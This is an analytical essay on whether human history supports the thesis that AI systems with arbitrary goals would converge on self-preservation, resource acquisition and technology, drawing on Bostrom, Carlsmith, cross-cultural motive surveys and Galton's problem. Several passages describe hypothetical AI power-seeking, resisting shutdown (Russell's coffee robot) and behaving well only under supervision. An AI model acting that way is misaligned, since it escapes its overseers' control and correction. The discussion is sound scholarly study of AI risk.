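# Why human history is a weak test of whether AI systems with arbitrary goals would converge on technology

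## The convergence claim and how human history entered the argument

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. Someone who saves up to visit a sister wants her company for its own sake and the train fare only as a means. Saying that an AI system "wants" an outcome means here that it selects its actions by how well they bring that outcome about.

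People use the thesis to forecast the behaviour of AI systems whose final goals nobody knows. If nearly every final goal gives an agent reason to stay in operation, gather resources and improve its tools, a forecaster can predict that behaviour without knowing the goal. Human history is one place to check the thesis. Societies that disagreed about gods, property and the good life adopted much the same technologies, including railways and nuclear weapons. But all of those societies consisted of human beings with similar evolved drives, such as fear of death or desire for status, so it is unclear how much their convergence can show about agents that lack such drives.

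*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the convergence thesis its standard form and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act well, since an agent could excel at planning and still lack the faculty that grasps them. The orthogonality thesis concerns only logical possibility, and Bostrom adds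 in a footnote that it does not imply engineers could easily give a superintelligent system whichever goal they liked.

Taken alone, the orthogonality thesis makes machine behaviour look unpredictable. Instrumental convergence restores some predictability. Bostrom's claim is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. An agent that calculates digits of pi need not care about survival at all, but it will calculate more digits if it keeps running. (Even this much leaves something to settle. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs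 an account of what it is to "promote" a goal in the first place.)

Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro, who argued for something similar in 2008 under the name "basic drives", but he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, yet one would not normally say that people have a drive to do it. The difference is easy to miss in evidence from humans, whose drives and instrumental goals often lead to the same behavior. A person may run from a fire out of fear, because their plans require them to be alive tomorrow, or for both reasons.

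Bostrom also infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them, and critics distinguish the two. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but denies that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that a billion dollars would be useful to have but isn't worth most people's while to pursue. Human history is a record of what people did, so it is direct evidence about what they pursue, but it is weaker evidence about how far they would go. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a machine superintelligence would push its technology to the limits of physical possibility whatever its goals, which goes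 far beyond adopting ploughs and steam engines.

### Technological perfection and its limits

Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean the instrumental goal of finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs. For example, a software agent might want algorithms that run faster on its existing hardware, while an agent that needs to build things might want methods that use cheaper materials and less energy.

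The claim is more modest than its name suggests. Bostrom weighs a technology's benefits against its drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it and of fitting it in with whatever the agent already uses. Gallow gives an extreme case: an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology first. Bostrom's own example, from history, is the Luddites, English handloom weavers who resisted mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers expected them to make their skills worthless, and so may have had good instrumental reasons for resisting. Bostrom concludes that one must judge a technology within a particular social setting and by the final values of a specified agent.

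That qualification is sensible, but it makes history harder to use as a test. A society that adopts the loom supports the thesis, but if weavers smash the loom, a defender can answer that its drawbacks were too great given what the weavers valued. Both outcomes fit the thesis unless someone specifies the drawbacks and the values in advance.

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals that can set policy for the whole world alone. He argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world as it preferred, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. But he also lists reasons it might hold back. It might have no use for a given capability, or developing it might take too many resources. It might have a final value that forbids the technology, or have already committed itself to not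 building it. It might also fear for its own stability, as a world government might fear inventions that make rebellion easier. Bostrom adds that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

The remark about arms races bears on the historical evidence because no human society has been a singleton. States built warships and factories partly because their neighbours had them, and a state that didn't risked being conquered by one that did. The human record therefore comes from societies with rivals, while Bostrom's most confident claim is about an agent without any. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a parallel conclusion about power. On his analysis, convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may be relatively uninformative about agents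 who live among many competitors, as people do now.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary goal"

An arbitrary goal can be any possible final goal, whether or not it resembles a human one. Writers use the term in at least three senses, and an argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

Writers sometimes use "arbitrary goals" to mean any goals that are logically possible. That meaning is enough for the orthogonality thesis but not for instrumental convergence, because some possible goals plainly give an agent the opposite reasons to those convergence predicts. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and who gets the opportunity straight away. Defenders of convergence accept such cases, which is why they write "almost any goal" or "most goals". But there are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no definite meaning until someone says how to weigh them.

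Mathematical treatments supply the weights by supposing that the goal is a random draw from a defined set. Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the desires better, and then spreads probability over all such functions. Tarsney works with a finite set of outcomes, each of which gets a utility between 0 and 1, and puts three conditions on the distribution from which the utilities come:

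- Any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes.
- Every region of possible assignments that has positive volume has some positive probability.
- An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes has probability zero, since such an agent has in effect no goals.

These conditions are a way of asking what one could predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its aims. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and Gallow assumes random goals only to see what would follow.

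A forecaster of real systems needs to know the range of goals that AI training might produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions (rules that score outcomes) under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, then "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to the set. An agent that has learned to reach the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere. The training-compatible set is far smaller than the set of all possible goals, but Krakovna and Kramar still assume, as a simplification, that the agent learns a random member of it.

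Thorstad doubts that counting possible goals reveals much about which goals an agent will end up with. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the two values gives another possible set of preferences, and if blackmail and murder are added as options, most of the possible sets favour crime. This doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber, because upbringing does not select values at random. He argues that training an intelligent system in reasonably well-selected environments doesn't either. By contrast, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises the worry that training would reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. A system that expected penalties for bad behaviour would behave well under supervision and earn high reward, which would strengthen whatever goals had led it to seek the reward.

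Comparisons between humans and conceivable minds, whether alien or artificial, concern all logically possible goals. The theorems about power and options assume that goals are drawn at random. Forecasts about the systems companies will build, and experiments on present systems, concern the goals that training produces. Human history might be a poor guide to randomly drawn goals but a much better guide to goals produced by training on human writing.

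### From human history to machines

Writers usually support instrumental convergence by reasoning about means and ends, not by appealing to history, and they use human cases to illustrate that reasoning. The introductory explainer *what is instrumental convergence* illustrates why an AI would resist changes to its goals by pointing out that a kind person would probably refuse to have their concern for others removed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The comparison is apt, but drivers bound for different places all stop for fuel because their cars have the same sort of engine, and watching only petrol cars would teach an observer nothing about sailing boats.

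Sometimes, though, human cases serve as evidence. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the conceptual argument for power-seeking in AI strong and the empirical evidence from AI systems weak. Hadshar supports the conceptual argument by quoting Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called instrumental convergence a very clear argument and added that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations". The remark comes from one of six interviews with researchers who work on existential risk. According to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, her view of AI risk rests roughly 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, and she gives more weight to theoretical arguments supported by examples, including instrumental convergence. The human cases therefore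 give her view some support, although she also regards the evidence for power-seeking as quite uncertain. She was speaking briefly and did not mention technology. Still, the comparison is a natural one, because firms and governments with many different official purposes try to stay in existence, build up reserves and buy better equipment.

Every society in the historical record is also made up of humans, and Bostrom's paper opens with a reason to think that this matters a great deal. He writes that human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we compare them on a human scale; their brains would look nearly identical, down to the types of neuron. An intelligent alien might well care about food, injury, offspring and perhaps its reputation because it evolved, but an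 artificial mind need not care about any of these.

Bostrom offers the passage as a warning against attributing human motives to machines, but it counts equally against predicting machine behaviour from human history. If human minds are much alike, their agreement is evidence about only a small part of the range of minds that the instrumental convergence thesis covers. Bostrom seems to recognise this. He says that much human accumulation of resources has to do with status, mates, friends and influence, and he gives separate reasons to expect a machine with no social world to accumulate resources anyway. For example, it could use spare matter and energy for backups and defences.

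How tight the cluster is remains debatable, because brain anatomy is indirect evidence about what people ultimately want. Bostrom also concedes in a note that differences that look small can have profound effects on function.

1. Human societies with opposed beliefs and institutions converged on many of the same technologies.
2. The people in those societies shared evolved drives, such as hunger, fear of death, attachment to kin and desire for status.
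3. Those drives alone would explain the convergence, because better tools make it easier to get food, safety and standing.
4. Therefore the convergence is only weak evidence about what agents without those drives would do.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The drives are a shared cause that makes several cases turn out alike, so agreement among those cases is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. We would expect human societies to have converged on technology if agents with almost any goal would do so, but we would expect the same history if only creatures with drives like ours would. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore close to 1, and the history hardly favours either hypothesis.

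The argument is compatible with a great deal of instrumental reasoning in human history. A farmer who adopts the plough to get a bigger harvest is reasoning from ends to means, whether or not people's appetite for power is itself evolved, which is disputed. On this argument, human ends varied too little to test a thesis about a wide range of ends. That doesn't show the thesis is false, since its reasoning about means and ends could be sound without historical evidence.

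The main reply is that shared drives do not settle what people ultimately want. People have starved themselves, given up having children and gone willingly to their deaths for religious and political causes, and on this view, ideologies that can override the drives so strongly are diverse enough to be informative. If societies with such different goals still adopted the same tools, part of the explanation must be that the tools are useful for almost any goal.

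## Surveys and ethnography on the drives human societies share

The argument that human history is weak evidence depends on people in very different societies having had similar evolved drives. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing ethnographies, the accounts that fieldworkers write of particular peoples, to find traits that appear in all of them, and by asking people in dozens of countries the same questions. The argument also depends on people wanting survival, security and standing for their own sake, not just because these things are useful. The evidence that the drives are present everywhere is much better than the evidence that people want these things for their own sake.

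### Motives that turn up everywhere

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known catalogue of shared traits. His 1991 book described an imaginary "Universal People" with all the features he believed every society to have. *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002) gives a later list of several hundred entries, which the psychologist Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate*. The list includes fear of death, shelter, attempts to heal the sick and magic to prolong life. It also includes prestige inequalities, pride, envy, property and weapons, as well as tool making, dependence on tools, and tools for making other tools.

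If the list is right, every society has these drives. That makes their effects hard to study, because the supposed cause and effect are both universal. Researchers have no society without a fear of death to compare with the others, so they can't check whether such a society would have made fewer tools.

A universal trait need not be innate, either. *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown's (2017) retrospective on the book, gives cooking with fire as an example of a universal that is strictly cultural. In his view, comparing many societies can establish that a trait is universal, but whether it belongs to human nature is a separate question. People everywhere presumably cook because cooking is useful given how humans digest food. A motive could be universal for a similar reason. Children in any society might come to seek other people's respect because they learn that it brings help, food and protection.

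Brown acknowledges that many ethnographies leave out the details needed to check a particular universal, so researchers rely on samples of existing studies, old texts, classroom questionnaires or comparisons between a few distantly related peoples. He would now reconsider his inclusion of the Oedipus complex, and other researchers have revised the claims about colour words that he summarised. Researchers have also mistakenly denied universals. Brown took up the subject after fieldworkers challenged several famous exceptions, including Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi had no sense of time and Margaret Mead's claim that Samoan adolescents were free of stress. He had also lost a bet against a colleague's claims about universal sex differences in sexual behaviour.

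### Whether people want status for its own sake

Status has had a more searching test. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed studies from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics and public health. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. To count as fundamental, a motive has to meet four conditions:

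- Satisfying it affects a person's long-term well-being and health, and not just their mood.
- It produces a wide range of behaviour aimed at satisfying it.
- It is not a by-product of some other motive.
- It operates in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria, though they describe the cross-cultural research as scant. The broadest study, by Tay and Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected reported greater well-being, even after the analysis controlled for how socially accepted they felt. The measure was crude, asking only whether people felt others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Other evidence does not rely on self-reports. A meta-analysis of 208 studies found that the stress hormone cortisol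 rose more than three times as much when other people might judge a person's performance as it did in stressful conditions without an audience.

The third condition matters most here, because an evolved drive can explain away human convergence only if it is more than a learned means to other things. Anderson and colleagues tested whether people seek status in order to belong. They found that status still predicted well-being and self-esteem when belonging was held constant, and that people do things for status that lose them friends, such as boasting. This is good evidence that people don't seek status only to belong, but it leaves largely open whether they seek it because it helps them get other things. Anderson and colleagues write that even readers who reject evolutionary explanations should expect a widespread status motive, because high-status people get more influence and better access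 to scarce resources. If that were the whole explanation, status-seeking would be an instrumental goal, and its presence in every society would be a modest example of instrumental convergence among humans.

Some behaviour seems too risky to be explained only by the benefits of status. Wilson and Daly, in research on Detroit that the review describes, found that threats to status were the most common trigger of killings between men, often after something as small as an argument over a pool table. A man who valued respect only for its benefits would seldom risk death or prison for so little. But a reputation for backing down can also be dangerous in a violent neighbourhood, so this evidence is not conclusive. People probably want status partly for itself and partly for what it brings, but nobody has measured the proportions.

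The desire for status also seems to be competitive. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. A desire like that could keep a whole society buying better goods indefinitely, because one person's gain cancels another's. Anderson and colleagues cite a small example from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, whose higher-earning men spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous items such as watches and radios. A historian who saw only that radios were spreading might conclude that people everywhere find them useful, and would miss that status is part of the reason for buying them.

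### How much motives and values differ between countries

A motive can exist in every society and still be much stronger in some than in others. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, asked 15,915 people about seven motives they considered products of evolution: self-protection, avoiding disease, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. Participants answered 66 items on a scale from 1 to 7. The first wave ran from 2016 to 2019 in 32 countries and the second during 2020 in 29.

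In the first wave, average scores for status ran from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal, and for self-protection from 3.59 in Germany to 5.52 in Uganda. Those gaps are large on a seven-point scale, but people within the same country differed more. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, counting every country equally, puts about 16% of the variation in status scores between countries and about 84% between people in the same country.

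Nor were the national averages very stable. The scores below come from five of the 19 countries that took part in both waves.

| Country | Status, 2016–19 | Status, 2020 | Disease avoidance, 2016–19 | Disease avoidance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.27 | 4.20 | 3.55 | 5.07 |
| China | 5.08 | 4.84 | 4.54 | 4.57 |
| Senegal | 5.81 | 5.78 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Spain | 3.76 | 4.26 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
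| United States | 4.37 | 3.70 | 4.05 | 5.13 |

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the jump in disease avoidance in Brazil and the United States, which suggests that the strength of a drive depends partly on circumstances. The changes in the drive for status are harder to interpret, because Pick and colleagues used convenience samples of students, local volunteers and paid online workers, and the two waves may have reached different kinds of people.

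The questionnaire also asked only how strongly people felt seven motives that the researchers had chosen beforehand, so it could not reveal others. The only sign that a society lacked one of the seven would have been a very low average for that motive. No country averaged below 3.5 for either status or self-protection in either wave, which is some evidence that none of them lacked these motives.

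Values researchers ask people what they consider most important. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Their respondents rated 56 or 57 values, most of which the researchers grouped into ten types, such as security, achievement and tradition. The main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations. Schwartz and Bardi then checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

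The samples ranked the values in very similar orders. Benevolence, roughly concern for the people one deals with regularly, came first in all three sets of samples, and power, which includes wealth, came last. Security was in the upper middle for the national samples and the teachers. Schwartz and Bardi compared each sample's ordering with the shared one, and 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

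The priorities people share do not look like those of a species driven by wealth and control. One explanation is that people exaggerate their benevolence. Schwartz and Bardi reply that answers to their survey predict behaviour, including how people vote, which occupations they choose and whether they cooperate. They also report that in Finland and Israel the wish to look good did not distort the ratings. The first reply does not rule out exaggeration. If everyone overstated their benevolence by the same amount, the ratings would still distinguish more cooperative people from less cooperative ones, but benevolence would rank too high for everybody. Another possible explanation is that guiding principles can differ from motives, since a person can sincerely put kindness first and still envy a colleague's promotion.

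In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much values vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three data sets that measured values in different ways: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values followed the pattern expected if members of a culture share their values. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out distortion from differences in how people use rating scales and from the tendency to judge oneself against one's neighbours.

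These findings count against the reply that human ideologies are diverse enough to test the convergence thesis. Most of the variety in goals is inside each country, so a list of sixty countries is not a list of sixty different sets of goals. Comparing individuals instead would help the reply, but historians mostly record which technologies whole societies adopted.

The surveys may also understate how much people disagree, because their categories are so general. A revolutionary and a missionary could both rate benevolence highest and still fight each other over what is good for people. People can therefore give benevolence the same rating while having very different ideas of how the world should be, and the reply is about those ideas. It applies less to survival and security, because people with different religious beliefs mean much the same thing by a safe home.

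### Unrepresentative samples and local routes to status

Much of this evidence comes from an unrepresentative sample of humanity. In discussing the weaknesses of research on universals, Brown refers to *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan. The paper argued that psychologists draw conclusions about all humans from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that these people are often outliers. The differences it reviewed included differences in motivation, visual perception, fairness and moral reasoning.

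The criticism applies more strongly to some studies than to others. Anderson and colleagues rely on experiments with business students and on research in American workplaces, and Henrich and his co-authors give good reason to distrust generalisations from those. The large surveys cover many more societies, but a student in Dakar and a student in Seoul have both spent years in school, live under a modern state and use money. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that their teachers and students had more schooling than the general public. Even their samples labelled as national were sometimes narrow: the Chinese respondents were factory workers in Shanghai, and the South Africans were employed white people in Midrand. If markets and schools have made people alike, these surveys would find shared motives even if evolution had not produced them.

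Peoples who lived outside states and markets would be the best check on that possibility. Ethnographers have described many of them, which makes Brown's list more valuable than its looseness would suggest. But an entry such as "fear of death" records only that the fear exists, not how strong it is or what people will give up because of it.

Culture also changes how people pursue the motives they share. Anderson and colleagues report research in which people in the United States sought status by showing competence, while Latin Americans sought it by showing generosity. In many small-scale societies, a man gains respect by hunting well. Local ideas of honour also affect how men respond to insults. In one experiment, a member of the research team bumped into male participants and insulted them. Men from the American South, where insults are more of a test of toughness, responded with more anger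 and larger rises in testosterone and cortisol than northerners did.

Brown and Anderson both accept this sort of variation, and it does not refute the claim that the underlying motives are universal. But it weakens the claim that shared drives alone explain the spread of technology. People who want respect pursue whatever their neighbours admire. A better weapon helps if that is hunting, and a bigger harvest helps if it is generosity, because it gives a person more to give away. Technology is little help in winning respect for humility or long fasts. Hunger and danger explain the spread of technology better, because people need food, walls and medicine to deal with them and cannot do so by impressing one another. The explanation from shared drives is therefore strongest for survival and security. For status, it must also explain why so many societies came to admire wealth or military strength.

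### Evolved dominance and the goals of machines

Some critics of arguments about AI risk conclude that machines will not have ambition, because human ambition comes from evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made this case in "Don't Fear the Terminator," published in *Scientific American* in 2019. They say that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise socially and leave more offspring. They argue that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, AI systems have not gone through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

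Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

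Pinker had made a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. Humans combine intelligence with ambition because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, and a designed system need not combine the two.

The psychological evidence only partly supports this. Anderson and colleagues exclude dominance, in the sense of influence gained through fear, from their review, and note that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental human need for it. Their review supports a much milder desire for respect. Brown lists dominance and submission as universal, but he also lists resistance to dominance.

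A bigger problem is that Bostrom and other defenders of instrumental convergence already accept most of what Zador, LeCun and Pinker say. They agree that intelligence does not supply goals, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. But they claim that a system without any love of power could still seek power as a means. The Scientific American article does not discuss that claim, and readers raised it with LeCun at once. The transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* includes his answers. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues the opposing case using his example of a robot that must stay switched on to fetch coffee.

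LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it irrelevant to machines people would really build. He said a robot's interest in preserving itself would end once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would build safeguards into its objective and add more when it behaved in unforeseen ways, much as societies use education and laws to correct the motives evolution gave people. If this failed, a second machine built to stop the first would win, given similar computing power. In these answers LeCun argued that engineers could control the problem, but he did not deny that a badly specified goal would give a machine reason to protect itself.

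LeCun addressed the thesis itself when he said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in non-social animals such as orangutans. The idea is plausible for animals. If it is right, human history would be an even worse guide to machines, because people's most energetic behaviour would come from motives that machines lack.

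The orangutan is poor evidence for this, however. An animal that lives alone and feeds itself has little to gain from ruling over others, so an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about means and ends might behave in much the same way. LeCun's other remarks in the same debate also imply that instrumental goals can be strong. He says that laws restrain people by creating instrumental subgoals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment, and that those subgoals often have to overcome greed and anger. Even if instrumental goals usually lose to hardwired ones in animals, a machine with a single objective would have no competing appetites to override them. Whether a trained AI system is more like the animals or the machine depends on what training puts into it, which we can't determine by studying orangutans or people.

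Zador also argued that human habits shape what forecasters imagine. Russell had insisted that in the situation he had defined, switching off the human was the optimal solution, even though nobody had given the robot any emotion. Zador agreed that it was a solution, but compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He argued that humans think of this solution first because killing rivals is something humans tend to do, although it is not especially common elsewhere in nature. On this view, human history is misleading evidence because it makes one strategy seem far more natural than it is. Both men could be right, since Russell was describing a simplified case and Zador was asking how often real cases resemble it.

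### Arguing from usefulness

Yudkowsky and Soares reach nearly the opposite conclusion about AI while agreeing that human motives are an accident of evolution. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, they trace empathy to early humans' need to predict one another. The easiest way was to use their own brains as a model, which is why a person winces when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people in another way and need not wince. They also trace friendship and romantic love to ancestral alliances and mating, and they think even curiosity took a form in humans that other minds need not share.

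They regard culture as a second source of chance in human history. They think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, helped end slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same view whatever course its history took. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have moved further from ours as those differences built up.

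Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also expect almost any superintelligence to push technology to its physical limits, as the previous section described. The two positions are consistent because the first is about final goals and the second is about means. But if human wants are the product of one primate's peculiar history, the fact that humans converged on steam engines cannot by itself show that minds with other wants would do the same.

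In Schwartz and Bardi's survey data, people across dozens of nations rank benevolence first among their values, an agreement at least as impressive as the spread of any technology. Anyone who infers from human history that advanced AI systems will want better tools should explain why the same kind of inference does not show that these systems will be kind. A sensible answer is that tools help with many different goals, while kindness mostly helps those who already care about others or need their cooperation. But that answer relies on how useful tools are and no longer on the human pattern.

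In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposes that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents who plan in the right way will, by default, have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. His reason, that power helps agents pursue their objectives, does not depend on how humans behave. He is also wary of arguing from one species to another. He calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight, and points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never had the fate of mice in their hands.

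This starting point lets Carlsmith answer the objection that humans often do not seek power, since plenty of capable people turn down promotions and never run for office. His hypothesis is about incentives, and an incentive can be outweighed. Seeking power means giving up time, friendships and sleep, and most people have little chance of getting much of it. Someone who declines a promotion to see more of their children may still know what the extra money could buy. The hypothesis also covers only agents that plan strategically and understand what power would do for them, which people do unevenly. Human restraint is therefore weak evidence against it, though it would be stronger evidence if people still declined power that was safe, required little sacrifice and was plainly useful for what they cared about.

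The other objection, made by Pinker and by Zador and LeCun, whom Carlsmith names among the critics he has in mind, is that humans seek power only because evolution made them want it. Even if that were true, it would explain human ambition without showing that power is useless to other agents. Evolution also gave people a taste for sugar, and sugar contains energy whether or not anyone enjoys it. If natural selection favoured a desire for standing because standing helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, then standing was useful for at least that one goal. Whether power would be equally useful for goals unlike survival and reproduction remains in dispute, and we cannot settle that by studying the ambitions of evolved creatures.

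Carlsmith's approach treats the thesis as a claim about usefulness, not human behaviour. A defender who sets aside contented monks and unambitious neighbours for that reason cannot then count emperors and arms manufacturers as evidence for the thesis. Human organisations are only a partial exception. Carlsmith notes that companies and countries can do far more than individuals along some dimensions, but that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways.

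## What a sample of related societies can and cannot show

Behaviour can still lend some support to a thesis about usefulness. If many societies that disagreed about gods and government all took up writing, then writing is probably useful for many purposes. But four hundred such societies make a better case than four only if each society is a separate test. Anthropologists have worried about this since the nineteenth century, and they can now partly correct for similarities that societies picked up from neighbours or ancestors. These corrections do not deal with what every society in the sample shares, such as human psychology.

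### Galton's problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor wanted to make anthropology more exact by counting. He tabulated customs of marriage and descent among about 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", pairs of customs that occurred together more often than expected by chance. For example, a little over thirty peoples named parents after their children, as the Bechuana of southern Africa did when they called the missionary Moffat Ra-Mary, father of Mary. Fourteen of these thirty or so peoples also required a husband to avoid his wife's relatives. About one people in seven overall had that rule, so chance would have produced only about four cases among thirty. Tylor hoped to infer from such figures which customs depended on "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

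The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that two peoples may share a custom because one copied it from the other or because both inherited it from a common ancestor (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*). *Parasites and politics*, a much later paper on comparing societies, reports his point that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. Suppose a single ancestral people had both of Tylor's customs and later split into fourteen peoples. Tylor would count fourteen cases of the two customs occurring together, although they had come together only once, perhaps by accident.

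Galton's problem is that societies borrow from one another and descend from common ancestors, so they are not independent cases. Copying mostly makes neighbours alike, but common descent can also make distant societies alike. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs, because both inherited them from the same Polynesian population.

One remedy is to choose societies that are not closely related. George Murdock and Douglas White compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, but even there they found patches of three to ten similar societies, depending on the trait. By a crude rule of thumb, the 186 cultures carry about as much information as 58 to 107 independent ones. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes a newer remedy from evolutionary biology, phylogenetic methods, in which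 researchers draw a family tree of populations and account for where each branch split off when they compare the populations at the tips.

Many researchers who compare modern nations do neither. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023), Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson collected 100 highly cited articles on economic development and cultural values, which contained 4,308 analyses. Only 42% of the articles on development and 8% of those on values included even one attempt to control for the non-independence of nations.

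Claessens and his co-authors then simulated data for 236 nations, in which neighbouring nations resembled each other in two traits that had no causal connection. An ordinary regression should give a false positive in about 5% of such datasets. When neighbours resembled each other strongly, the rate reached as high as 77%. Controlling for latitude, a common precaution, left it above 50%. When the resemblance followed language ancestry instead of distance, the ordinary regression gave false positives in up to 36% of datasets.

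Claessens and colleagues also reran twelve published findings with controls for distance and language ancestry. With these controls, six of the twelve were compatible with no relationship. They mostly redid the first and simplest analysis in each paper, so they do not claim to have refuted the six, and a fuller analysis might still support some of them.

Their preferred remedy is disputed. Wolfer and Koplenig, in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, argue that the statistical models that did best in the simulations did so because of "leakage", meaning that they received information they would not have in a fair test. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and his co-authors answer that the usual controls fail to reduce false positives whether or not another kind of model does better. That answer seems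 right but limited, because a researcher can be sure that a sample of nations contains fewer independent cases than nations and still not know how many fewer.

### Convergence in the Seshat databank

The best measurements of convergence between societies come from Seshat, a databank where researchers work with historians and archaeologists to record what scholars know about past societies. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues used it to study 414 polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that occupied 30 places at various times between the beginnings of farming and 1900. To limit Galton's problem, the researchers divided the world into ten regions and chose one place in each where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between.

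They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, specialised literature and money. All nine were positively correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.88. A single scale, weighted to capture as much of the variation in the nine as possible, accounted for 77.2% of it. A past society's population is therefore a good guide to whether it had written records and professional judges.

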